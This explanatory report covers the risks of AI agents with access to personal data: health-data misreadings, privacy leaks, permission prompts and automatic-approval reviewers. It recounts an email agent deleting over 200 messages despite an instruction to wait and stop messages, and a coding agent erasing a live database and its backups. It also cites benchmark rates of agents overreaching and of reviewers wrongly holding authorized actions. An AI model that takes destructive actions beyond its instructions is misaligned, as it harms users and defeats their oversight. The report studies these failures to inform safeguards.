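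For the Thursday request, asking which appointment to move would help the agent contact the right people, but it wouldn't stop the agent from telling them the reason. Asking "Should I say why?" would prevent that, but the agent would first have to realize that the reason is sensitive, and then it can usually leave the reason out without asking. Asking makes more sense when leaving it out would make the message useless, as when the sister needs to know which clinic to drive to and the agent can't tell whether she knows about the illness.

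Asking the user isn't a perfect safeguard either, because users with permission fatigue may approve requests without reading them. A question that shows the exact message and recipient would give the user more to judge than "May I contact people about Thursday?", but they would still have to read it.

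## Wrong conclusions and unwanted changes

An agent can harm its user without disclosing any data. It may misread a health record that it had permission to read. It may also delete an email, cancel an appointment or switch off a reminder that the user wanted to keep.

### How health data misleads an agent

A health store holds what a person's devices and apps recorded, which can differ a lot from what happened. If someone sleeps seven hours every night but wears their watch on only four nights of the week, the store holds 28 hours of sleep for that week. An agent that divides by seven will report four hours a night and may warn of a serious lack of sleep. Dividing by four gives the right answer here, but would mislead if the person took the watch off on bad nights.

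HealthKit returns an empty result when the user has denied access, which hides the refusal from the agent and can lead it to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a user who takes medication for high blood pressure shares their readings but not their medications. The agent sees normal readings and no medication, and may conclude that the user doesn't need treatment, when the medication is keeping the readings normal.

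New devices and mixed units can make data seem to show a change that didn't happen. A new watch may measure resting heart rate differently from the old one, so the figure jumps on the day the user switches. A blood sugar of 5.5 millimoles per liter, the unit common in Europe, is the same as 99 milligrams per deciliter, the unit common in the United States. HealthKit attaches a unit to each measurement, so confusion is more likely when an agent combines HealthKit data with lab reports or spreadsheets.

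Some of these problems have been tested directly. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted faults in tables of real data and asked language models questions that they could answer only by noticing the faults. The instructions told the models to watch for such faults. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write and run code, answered every question correctly when the tables were clean. Its accuracy fell to 79.2% when units or formats varied, 50.9% when values were missing and 41.1% when entries contradicted each other, such as a body mass index that didn't match the person's height and weight. These models date from 2025, so today's may do better.

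Models also tend not to check whether they have enough data. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and elsewhere, scored plans for analyzing data from wearable devices. An ordinary Gemini 2 model scored 5.3% on checking that the necessary data was available, while an agent built for the purpose scored 66.5%. The researchers had excluded people who wore their devices too little, so ordinary users' data would probably be harder to handle.

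The risks from new devices and hidden refusals are mostly inferred. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight benchmarks and classified 27,801 of their test questions. Only 0.2% concerned the quality of the data, and no benchmark tested whether a system detects a change in how the data was produced. None of the studies described here tests a hidden refusal either.

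### The Washington Post's test

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected ChatGPT Health to ten years of data from his Apple Watches, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for a simple score for his heart health and got an F, according to his column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). After he added his medical records, the grade rose to a D.

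Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and said his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless" and said the product was "not ready for any medical advice". ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are too low by an average of 13%. ChatGPT also gave weight to heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgment.

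Fowler also found that his recorded resting heart rate swung widely whenever he got a new watch, but ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear sign of his health. This is a real example of the problem with changing devices, although nobody established how much of each swing came from the watch.

When Fowler repeated his question, ChatGPT's grade ranged from an F to a B. In some conversations it left out his age, his sex or recent blood tests, even though it had access to them. Anthropic's Claude varied less, with grades from a C to a B-minus, but it also wasn't critical enough of the VO2 max estimate. Neither suggested the extra blood test his doctor ordered, which checks for a risk factor for heart disease.

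OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Both companies said their products can't replace a doctor. Fowler responded that if they can't grade a person's heart health, they should decline to.

This was one man's experience, and others had better ones. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease. Gleason's results were much more accurate. Fowler did like ChatGPT for drawing charts and answering narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. But the inconsistent grades for his heart are a problem regardless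 of which doctor or chatbot was right, because the same data can't justify both an F and a B.

### Controlled studies of health answers

A larger test, by Google, suggests that records do make answers more helpful. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), Sayres, Chen and colleagues matched 2,257 questions with real patients' records, with identifying details removed. Gemini answered each question without a record, with a short summary (demographics, conditions and medications) and with the full clinical notes. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, average helpfulness was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

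The clinicians found no significant difference between answers based on the summary and those based on the full notes, although an automated rater preferred the latter. However, the rater flagged mistakes about time in 5.7% of answers based on the full notes, compared with 2.8% of those based on the summary. For example, the model sometimes treated discontinued medications as current. In one answer, it presented an abscess diagnosed in August as the reason for a lab culture taken in November.

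The study also comes close to testing a hidden refusal. One question was about mammogram results that weren't in the patient's record. When the model had the full notes, it pointed out that the results were missing, but when it had only the summary, it invented some. An agent might also invent test results if a user has refused it access to them. The model rarely made up information like this, and Google was testing its own model.

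Invented causes seem to be much more common than invented results. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write 14,922 explanations of days on which a student's sleep, activity or mood was unusual. The models usually described the day correctly, then blamed it on something the data didn't show, such as stress or social withdrawal. The researchers scored each explanation against a checklist of 16 kinds of unsupported claim. Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the average score by about 40%.

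Giving the models more data didn't reliably help. In the dataset with the most detail about students' courses, the score barely changed as the researchers added context. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details supply material for a plausible story without establishing a cause. An agent that can read both a calendar and health data has many such details. It might blame a bad night's sleep on a work deadline the next day, when the cause was a noisy neighbor. All three models were small, so the leading assistants may invent fewer causes.

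Accurate data can also make a model's response miss something more important. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Adding lab results, vital signs and examination findings raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But in one case, where a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help disappeared when normal lab results were added. It appeared in all 16 responses without the lab results and in none with them, although the results had no bearing on the danger.

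ChatGPT Health also recommended care that was too slow in 52% of responses to emergencies. That figure comes from only two conditions, and most of the errors were about an asthma attack. ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes every time. The researchers typed in the cases, so the study doesn't test how well ChatGPT finds the relevant facts in connected records.

In the study by Heydari and colleagues, clinicians judged that 83% of the purpose-built agent's health summaries carried little or no potential for harm, 15% could do mild harm and 2% could do moderate or severe harm. Even at 2%, a widely used product could produce many summaries that could do moderate or severe harm.

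### Deleted emails and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent that was sorting her email. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

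The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) described screenshots in which Yue sent it instant messages ordering it to stop while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

Yue's instruction had been clear, but Dataconomy reported that the large inbox triggered a process that removed it. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents often shorten earlier parts of a long session, and an instruction can be lost. The test inbox was probably too small for this to happen. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. However, the agent could lose that promise in the same way.

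It is unclear how many of the emails Yue recovered. Many mail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks, so she may have been able to restore them.

The software company PocketOS had a worse accident in 2026, while moving one of its systems. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an account by Jer Crane of PocketOS. An agent in the programming tool Cursor had enough access to delete the company's live database, and did so without asking anyone to confirm. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to realistically stop it. It erased the backups too, because they were on the same storage volume. It is also unclear how much the company later recovered.

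Muse sent an unwanted message that gave Matt Robb's home address to the buyer of his keyboard. Robb couldn't undo that disclosure the way he might have restored a deleted file from a trash folder.

### How often agents go beyond the request

Qu and colleagues measured how often programming agents do more than a harmless request calls for. They ran four agents through 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious trash and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. The agent goes too far if it deletes the password file along with the trash. On a phone, an agent asked to tidy the address book could delete the entry for a doctor the user hadn't called for years.

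Three of the agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, so how often an agent overreaches depends heavily on the software around the model.

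The true rates may be somewhat lower. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with automatic permission checks switched off. A person also reviewed a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring software had flagged were acceptable.

Telling an agent what it may touch reduces overreach but doesn't eliminate it. In a set of 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 15.8% of runs without a statement of its limits and in 3.9% with one. The benefit was only 2.6 percentage points in a more varied test with another model. Yue's case shows that an agent can also lose the statement partway through.

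Models do much better when they only have to judge one action. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave 30 model configurations proposed workplace actions with the relevant evidence and asked whether to proceed with each one or hold it for review. Overall, they allowed unsafe actions 1.0% of the time but wrongly held authorized ones 28.1% of the time.

The 1.0% figure may make the models look better than they are, because many scenarios came from well-known incidents. The models correctly judged 98.5% of a set of these, but only 63.8% of similar-looking scenarios in which the evidence showed that the action was fine. For example, all 30 configurations stopped a batch of 12,400 debt notices based on an unlawful calculation, but 24 of them also stopped a single notice that had passed every legal check.

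Real requests are also vaguer than these scenarios. Serdar and Mertayak cite another benchmark, UnderSpecBench, which varied how clear the request was and how much damage the agent could do. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. None of these three tests used a personal calendar or address book, so the rates for phone assistants are unknown.

### Which changes can be undone

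Some mistakes matter more because they are harder to reverse. Serdar and Mertayak's severity score gives an error four times as much weight when the action is hard to reverse as when it is easy to reverse. The table applies this idea to personal data, listing changes from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is approximate because it depends on the service and how soon the user notices.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
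|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody else could see it |
| Add an event without guests | Delete it | Plans the user made because of it |
| Archive an email or move it to the trash | Move it back before the service empties the trash | A reply the user didn't send in time |
| Overwrite a phone number or an event's details | Restore an earlier copy, if there is one | Calls to the wrong number until someone notices |
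| Cancel an appointment | Book it again | A longer wait, if someone else has taken the slot |
| Invite a guest to an event | Withdraw the invitation | The guest's knowledge of the event |
| Delete something permanently | Restore it from a separate backup | Anything added since the last backup |
| Send a message | Usually impossible once the recipient has read it | The recipient's knowledge, and whatever they did because of it |

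Overwriting can be more dangerous than its place in the table suggests, because it is harder to notice than deletion. A user may soon notice that a contact has disappeared, but a wrong number looks normal until someone tries to call it. Synchronization also copies a bad change to the user's other devices, so a second phone does not serve as a backup.

Operating systems mostly grant permissions without regard to how hard a change is to undo. On an iPhone, an agent with full calendar access can add an event, which is easy to undo, but it can also delete ten years of events.

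### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Drafts are the safest option because the agent prepares a change and the user carries it out, but they leave work for the user. Someone who asks an agent to reply to forty emails and gets forty drafts saves typing but still has to read them all. Drafts also protect the user only if the agent can't send them. In Yue's case, the suggestions were meant to serve as drafts, but the agent could also delete.

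For larger jobs, an agent can show a preview of everything it will change. A preview of a contact merge is easy to check if it shows both entries, and the user would probably notice if they belonged to two different people called Maria Lopez. A preview of 200 deletions is much harder to check, because the one important email may be the 143rd. The preview can also go out of date if a new message arrives before the deletion.

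An undo period delays the final step or keeps the old version for a while. An email program might wait several seconds before sending a message, and a trash folder might keep a file for weeks. This barely inconveniences the user when the agent gets things right. But it works only if the user notices the mistake in time, and people often use agents so that they can do something else. Someone who is driving, for example, is unlikely to catch a mistake within a few seconds.

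Backups can help as a last resort, but only if the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Restoring an old copy of an address book can also erase correct changes made since, and it cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

Asking the user for confirmation can prevent a mistake altogether, but the agent should ask before the first action that is hard to undo, which may be early in the task. An agent that cancels an appointment before asking for approval has already risked leaving the user without one. Yue relied only on an instruction to ask for confirmation, which a model can lose or misread. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the confirmation so that it still applies when that happens.

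Even an enforced confirmation works only if someone reads it. In Yan's experiment, about a third of people who saw every prompt still approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, even though their task didn't require the deletion. A second model that screens actions could reduce the number of prompts, but if it wrongly held 28% of authorized actions, many of those prompts would return.

Quantity limits could cover some of these gaps. A mail service could let an agent move ten messages to the trash and then require approval for more. That wouldn't have prevented Yue's first ten deletions, but it would have given her time to reach the Mac mini. The user also needs a stop button that works from any device and halts the program directly, because the agent may not act on a message asking it to stop.

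### A sent message and a changed medication reminder

If the agent in the Thursday example misunderstands "people" and cancels on a client whose meeting is on Friday, the user can send a correction within minutes. But by then the client may have given the time to someone else, and the client also learns from the correction that the user has handed their messages to software that makes mistakes.

Asking the user to confirm the client's name and the exact text might not prevent this. The message would look right, because "I can't make Thursday" is what the user asked the agent to say. The mistake would stand out only if the prompt also showed the meeting and its date. Holding every message for ten minutes would give the user longer to notice, but it would also delay urgent messages, such as one to a sister who is about to set off to collect the user.

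A changed medication reminder is almost the reverse, because the setting is easy to restore but the effects may not be easy to undo. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate reminders. It finds two with the same drug name, one at 8 a.m. and one at 8 p.m., and deletes the second. The user can restore it in seconds once they notice it's gone, but with no reminder to alert them, they may skip the evening dose for a week.

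An undo button or a backup would restore the reminder but not the missed doses, and a preview with the text "Remove 1 duplicate" would hide the problem. It would be better for the agent to ask "Stop reminding you to take this medicine at 8 p.m.?" and leave the old reminder running until the user answers. The agent could also check the prescription, if the user has shared it, but an old record might list a dose that a doctor has since changed. Little evidence exists on how well agents handle this kind of task. Of the eight health benchmarks that Mirhosseini and Sefidgar reviewed, only one included questions about how a person's use of medication varies.

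## How much usefulness is lost when access is limited

When an agent leaves an old medication reminder on until the user answers a question, the user loses a few seconds. Other limits can make an agent much less useful. It may stop halfway through a task, leave out a detail the recipient needed, or hand back so many decisions that the user might as well have done the job alone. Researchers have started to measure these losses, though mostly in programming or in simulations of personal tasks.

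### When it is worth asking

A simple model shows what the choice between asking and acting depends on. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It uses four quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the user doesn't want the action
- *L*: the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action
- *d*: the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when a prompt appears
- *c*: the cost of interrupting the user, in the same units as *L*.

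If the agent acts without asking, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the user catches some of the unwanted actions, which reduces the average loss by *d* × *p* × *L*, but every prompt costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are unwanted, each unwanted action causes a loss of 100, and each permission prompt causes a loss of 0.5 by interrupting the user. If users catch half of the unwanted actions, a prompt prevents an average loss of 1.0 and is worthwhile. If permission fatigue reduces that share to a fifth, a prompt prevents an average loss of only 0.4 and isn't worthwhile. Prompts break even when users catch a quarter of the unwanted actions.

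Permission prompts also take up users' time. In Yan's experiment, people who saw every prompt spent about 8 seconds on each one and blocked 60% of the overreach. If 2% of an agent's actions were unwanted, prompts like these would save time overall only if the average unwanted action took up more than about 11 minutes of the user's time. That favors asking before an agent emails a manager, but not before it adds an event that the user could delete in seconds. The 8 seconds doesn't include the time people need to get back to what they were doing, or the delay if they are away from the phone.

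The model's most important limitation is that it uses averages, which can hide rare but severe losses. Suppose one action in 10,000 would cause a loss of 10,000. The average loss is 1.0 per action, so a prompt that catches 40% of these actions saves 0.4 on average. That is less than the 0.5 lost to each interruption, so under the model it is better not to ask. But one such mistake is as bad as 20,000 interruptions. Someone whose diagnosis might reach their employer could reasonably want the prompt anyway, just as people buy insurance that costs them more on average than it pays out.

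The model also treats each prompt separately, although every extra prompt may make users less careful with the next. It leaves out wanted actions that users refuse by mistake. Yan's participants who saw every prompt refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. The model also includes only two choices, asking or acting, although an agent can often avoid the problem by leaving out a sensitive detail.

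### Predicting the user's answer

If software could predict how a user would answer permission requests, most interruptions would disappear. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (November 2025).

In one study, 205 people in the United States trained an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data in areas such as health, travel and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that the agent might request too much.

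Participants often shared too much despite the warnings. When they wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The prediction system first found participants who had made similar decisions to a person and used their choices to predict what that person would decide. It gave the most confident of these predictions to a language model, along with some of the person's earlier decisions and a description of the person that included their age range, education, use of AI and attitudes to privacy. The language model predicted whether the person would allow or refuse each new request. The researchers tested the system on 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

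| What the system could use or decide | Requests it decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier decisions, all requests | 100% | 85.1% |
| The user's earlier decisions, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| No earlier decisions by the user, all requests | 100% | 66.9% |

The 94.4% figure is easy to misread. Wu and colleagues also report that the system left 74.1% of requests undecided at this level of confidence, which means it decided 25.9%.

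If an agent needs 20 permission decisions a day, the system would get about three wrong at 85.1% accuracy. It wrongly refused 14.8% of the requests that people would have allowed and wrongly granted 15.2% of those they would have refused. People in the study allowed more than twice as many requests as they refused, so with the same mix, the three daily errors would be about two wrongful refusals and one wrongful grant. A wrongful refusal might only lead to a retry or a poorer answer. But with one wrongful grant a day, in a month the agent would share nearly 30 pieces of data that the user wanted to keep private.

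If the system acted only on confident predictions, it would make about two mistakes a week. The user would still have to make about 15 of the 20 daily decisions.

For a new user, the system would make nearly seven mistakes a day. Approving every request would have been right slightly more often (69% of the time), but it would have granted every request that people wanted to refuse. The system's accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the user's decisions from just one to four earlier scenarios.

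Even the 85.1% figure may be too favorable, because the test used only "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of their answers, participants decided for one occasion only and wanted to be asked again next time. These decisions are probably harder to predict, since the people making them hadn't settled on a rule.

Accuracy also varied by type of data and by person. It was 92.0% for requests involving a calendar but 76.4% for those involving text messages. The system got every decision right for about one person in eight, but only 49.0% right for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

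### Whether predicted consent is consent

If software approves a request that the user never sees, the user hasn't given informed or specific consent to it, even if the software correctly guessed that they would say yes. Similarly, a friend who takes your car without asking doesn't have your permission, even if you would probably have lent it.

Prediction can also repeat the user's mistakes, because a system that learns from people who overshare will learn to overshare for them. In Yan's experiment, participants saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. It isn't obvious whether a system should predict the earlier answer or the later one.

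*PrivacySIM* tested whether language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models were given information about people's attitudes to privacy and experience with AI, but not their earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so the 40.4% isn't comparable with the 66.9% for a choice between allowing and refusing. But the result suggests that a general description of someone is a poor basis for deciding on their behalf.

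Wu and colleagues reply that users would keep control because they could decide whether to accept the system's decisions, and the system would refer uncertain cases to them. A complete product would also need ways to revoke permissions and correct mistakes. The researchers present their system as a proof of concept.

This reply is fairly convincing if a user has knowingly handed over a limited kind of decision, as an employer might let a secretary tell callers when the employer is free. The user has then consented to the arrangement, even if not to each disclosure. The reply is much weaker when the user discovers a week later that a permission was wrongly granted, because revoking it doesn't retrieve the data. Having the user check every decision in advance would prevent this, but it would bring back all the prompts.

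One alternative is to apply the same rules to every user of an agent. Michael and Roesner note that many recent proposals do this, and object that users' needs differ.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent, used to ask people to approve most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives a figure of 97%.

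Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work. People may find a whole plan easier to judge than a single command, or plans may contain more to object to.

In auto mode, software replaces most of the prompts.

1. Claude proposes an action. It can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without further review.
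2. For most other actions, a separate language model makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the model flags the action, it considers the same action again and reasons about it in more detail.
4. If it still objects, it blocks the action, and Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

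The reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving something.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, but that is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. The quick check alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added the slower check and accepted more misses to get far fewer needless blocks.

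In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent could similarly treat "tell people I can't make Thursday" as permission to tell them why.

A user can also request a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users requested and auto mode allowed when it ran with a different reviewing model from the one Anthropic uses. One also overwrote the project's source code, and the other deleted three tables from a database. The paper's system first runs a command in an isolated copy and shows the reviewer what changed. This added almost nothing to the time or cost of a review, and it led the agent to finish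 both jobs safely.

### People compared with software

Anthropic also compared its reviewer with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid to do programming work. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

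The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, it found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the difference may partly reflect the people and projects in each group.

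The table compares the results with those for personal data. Each study had its own tasks and definition of an unwanted action, so the comparison is rough.

| Who or what made the decision | Unwanted actions stopped | Wanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's programming study | 13.6% | Not reported |
| People who saw every prompt in Yan's experiment | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Prediction system by Wu and colleagues, with the user's history | 84.8% | 14.8% |
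| Reviewer in Claude Code, on real actions (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% |

With the invented numbers in the ask-or-act model, a permission prompt is worthwhile only if users catch more than a quarter of unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers fell well short of that, but Yan's participants passed it easily. This is likely in part because 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language.

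If this explanation is right, *p* and *d* are linked. As agents make fewer mistakes, people will have less reason to read the prompts and will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Prompts may therefore protect people least when the agent is usually reliable.

### How far the programming evidence carries over

Some of these findings probably apply to personal data. People are likely to stop reading prompts about their calendar for the same reasons programmers stop reading prompts about commands. A reviewer that interprets a programmer's consent too broadly may also interpret a request to send a message too broadly.

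The accuracy figures are much less likely to carry over to personal data. Auto mode lets Claude read files without review because reading can't change them, but with personal data, reading is often the step that needs review. If someone doesn't want an agent to open their test results, a system that checks only what the agent does afterward doesn't protect them.

Auto mode also checks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but an email to a manager looks routine, and whether the word "oncology" belongs in it depends on what the manager already knows. The reviewer would see the text of the email but not the calendar entry the word came from, because Anthropic hides the results of Claude's tool calls from the reviewer.

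The only direct test on personal tasks, Yan's experiment, used 18 scripted actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the screening model unnecessarily asked users about three of those 11. That rate, 27%, is much higher than 0.4%, but 18 actions are too few to establish how often unnecessary prompts would occur in ordinary use.

Automatic approval is spreading beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company noted that its published safety data covered only Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, but the configuration for organizations under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started with manual approval.

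### What privacy safeguards cost

Narrowing access can make tasks fail. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had two models choose which permissions each of 100 workplace tasks needed. One model withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and the other in 21%.

Another approach is to let the agent read personal data but control what it shares. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans each disclosure before the agent acts.

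1. It rates how sensitive the data is and checks whether information would move from one setting to another, such as from family to work.
2. It plans the task and chooses the smallest pieces of data that each recipient needs.
3. It predicts what each recipient could work out by combining those pieces with what they already know.
4. It checks whether each disclosure fits the setting in which the information originated.
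5. It approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

In the Thursday example, the third step might show that the manager could learn as much from a cancer clinic's name as from the word "oncology".

The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 5,873 simulated tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media posts. The tasks came in sequences of four to eight, with new messages and events arriving between tasks. For each sensitive fact, a hidden list specified who was allowed to know it. A language model scored how well the agent completed each task, from 0 to 1.

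| Model | Tasks with a privacy failure, without PrivacyFlow | With PrivacyFlow | Usefulness score, without PrivacyFlow | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 6.6% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 3.4% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% | 9.3% | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 4.9% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
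| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% | 6.0% | 0.902 | 0.716 |

PrivacyFlow reduced privacy failures by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. The loss of usefulness varied much more. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost very little, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost about a fifth of its score.

Most of this loss doesn't seem to come from preventing leaks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks, and only 26 of those fixes made the task fail. It caused 240 new failures in all, but 201 of them were in tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. In most of those 201, the agent left an important detail out of a message or used the wrong settings. Better planning might recover much of the lost usefulness without causing more leaks.

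By design, an agent could complete every task in the benchmark without sharing anything improperly, so the benchmark can't measure how much usefulness is lost by protecting privacy when a task does require a difficult disclosure. The tasks and users were also simulated.

PrivacyFlow also took about four times as long with Gemini 3.8 Flash and used nearly three times as much text. It asked the user a question in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If approved requests count as private, 98.2% of GPT-5.4's task sequences had no violation and earned at least half of the possible usefulness score. But the simulated user approved most plans, and a real person asked to approve something in nearly every task might stop reading the questions.

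### Whether a privacy instruction is enough

A much simpler safeguard is to tell the agent to protect the user's privacy. Two studies tested this and got different results. They used separate benchmarks that are both called PrivacyBench. One is the set of tasks for PrivacyFlow, and the other comes from the paper *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, December 2025).

In the 2025 benchmark, an assistant can search an imaginary person's messages, blog posts, purchases and conversations with AI. Some of these contain secrets that the person has shared with only a few people. Another language model plays someone who talks to the assistant for up to ten rounds and tries to learn a secret, by asking directly or by steering the conversation toward it. A leak counts only if the assistant reveals the whole secret to someone who isn't allowed to know it.

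On average, a privacy instruction reduced leaks from 15.80% of conversations to 5.12%. The assistants also became better at sharing secrets with people who were allowed to know them. In conversations with these people, they wrongly withheld a secret 27.8% of the time on average, compared with 35.7% without the instruction.

Some assistants did worse with the instruction, however. On direct questions, Kimi K2 leaked more (18.1%, up from 14.6%). On indirect questions, GPT-5 Nano leaked less but wrongly withheld secrets far more often (38.4%, up from 23.9%). The instruction also didn't limit what the assistants read. They still retrieved documents containing secrets in more than 60% of the turns in which the other person wasn't allowed to know them, so only the language model's judgement kept those secrets out of its replies.

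In the PrivacyFlow study, Staab and colleagues tested a privacy instruction on three models. It barely helped, changing the share of tasks without a privacy failure by at most 3.2 percentage points. With the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often as before, but its usefulness score fell from 0.846 to 0.759, the same score it had with PrivacyFlow.

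The difference may come from the tasks. In the 2025 benchmark, someone is trying to learn a secret, so an assistant warned about secrets has a fairly clear cue to refuse. In the PrivacyFlow tasks, the agent is usually writing an ordinary email, and the private details are mixed with ones the recipient needs. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also counted leaks differently and had only one model, Kimi K2, in common. The Thursday request is more like the PrivacyFlow tasks, because nobody is trying to find out about the user's illness.

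### When narrower access costs nothing

Limiting an agent's access doesn't make it less useful if the limit removes only access the task doesn't need. For example, an agent that answers questions about a calendar doesn't need to delete events. But it can be hard to recognize such a limit in advance. In Yan's experiment, a ban on reading private data would have blocked no required actions, but the "never" rules that participants set for other kinds of actions blocked 11 in total.

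Less detailed data can also be just as useful. Staab and colleagues describe an agent that shared an exact street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a ZIP code. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent could sometimes replace a child's name or travel details with dummy values. In Google's study of health questions, clinicians judged answers based on a short summary of a patient's record to be about as helpful as those based on the full notes.

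Many leaks don't help the agent complete its task, even though 86% to 92% of leaks without PrivacyFlow happened in tasks that the agent completed successfully. When PrivacyFlow fixed a leak by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the fix made the task fail only 7% of the time.

In the Thursday example, an agent could start by seeing only when the user is busy or free. If the medical appointment turned out to be the one to move, the agent could ask to see only that entry, and the user would know why it was asking.

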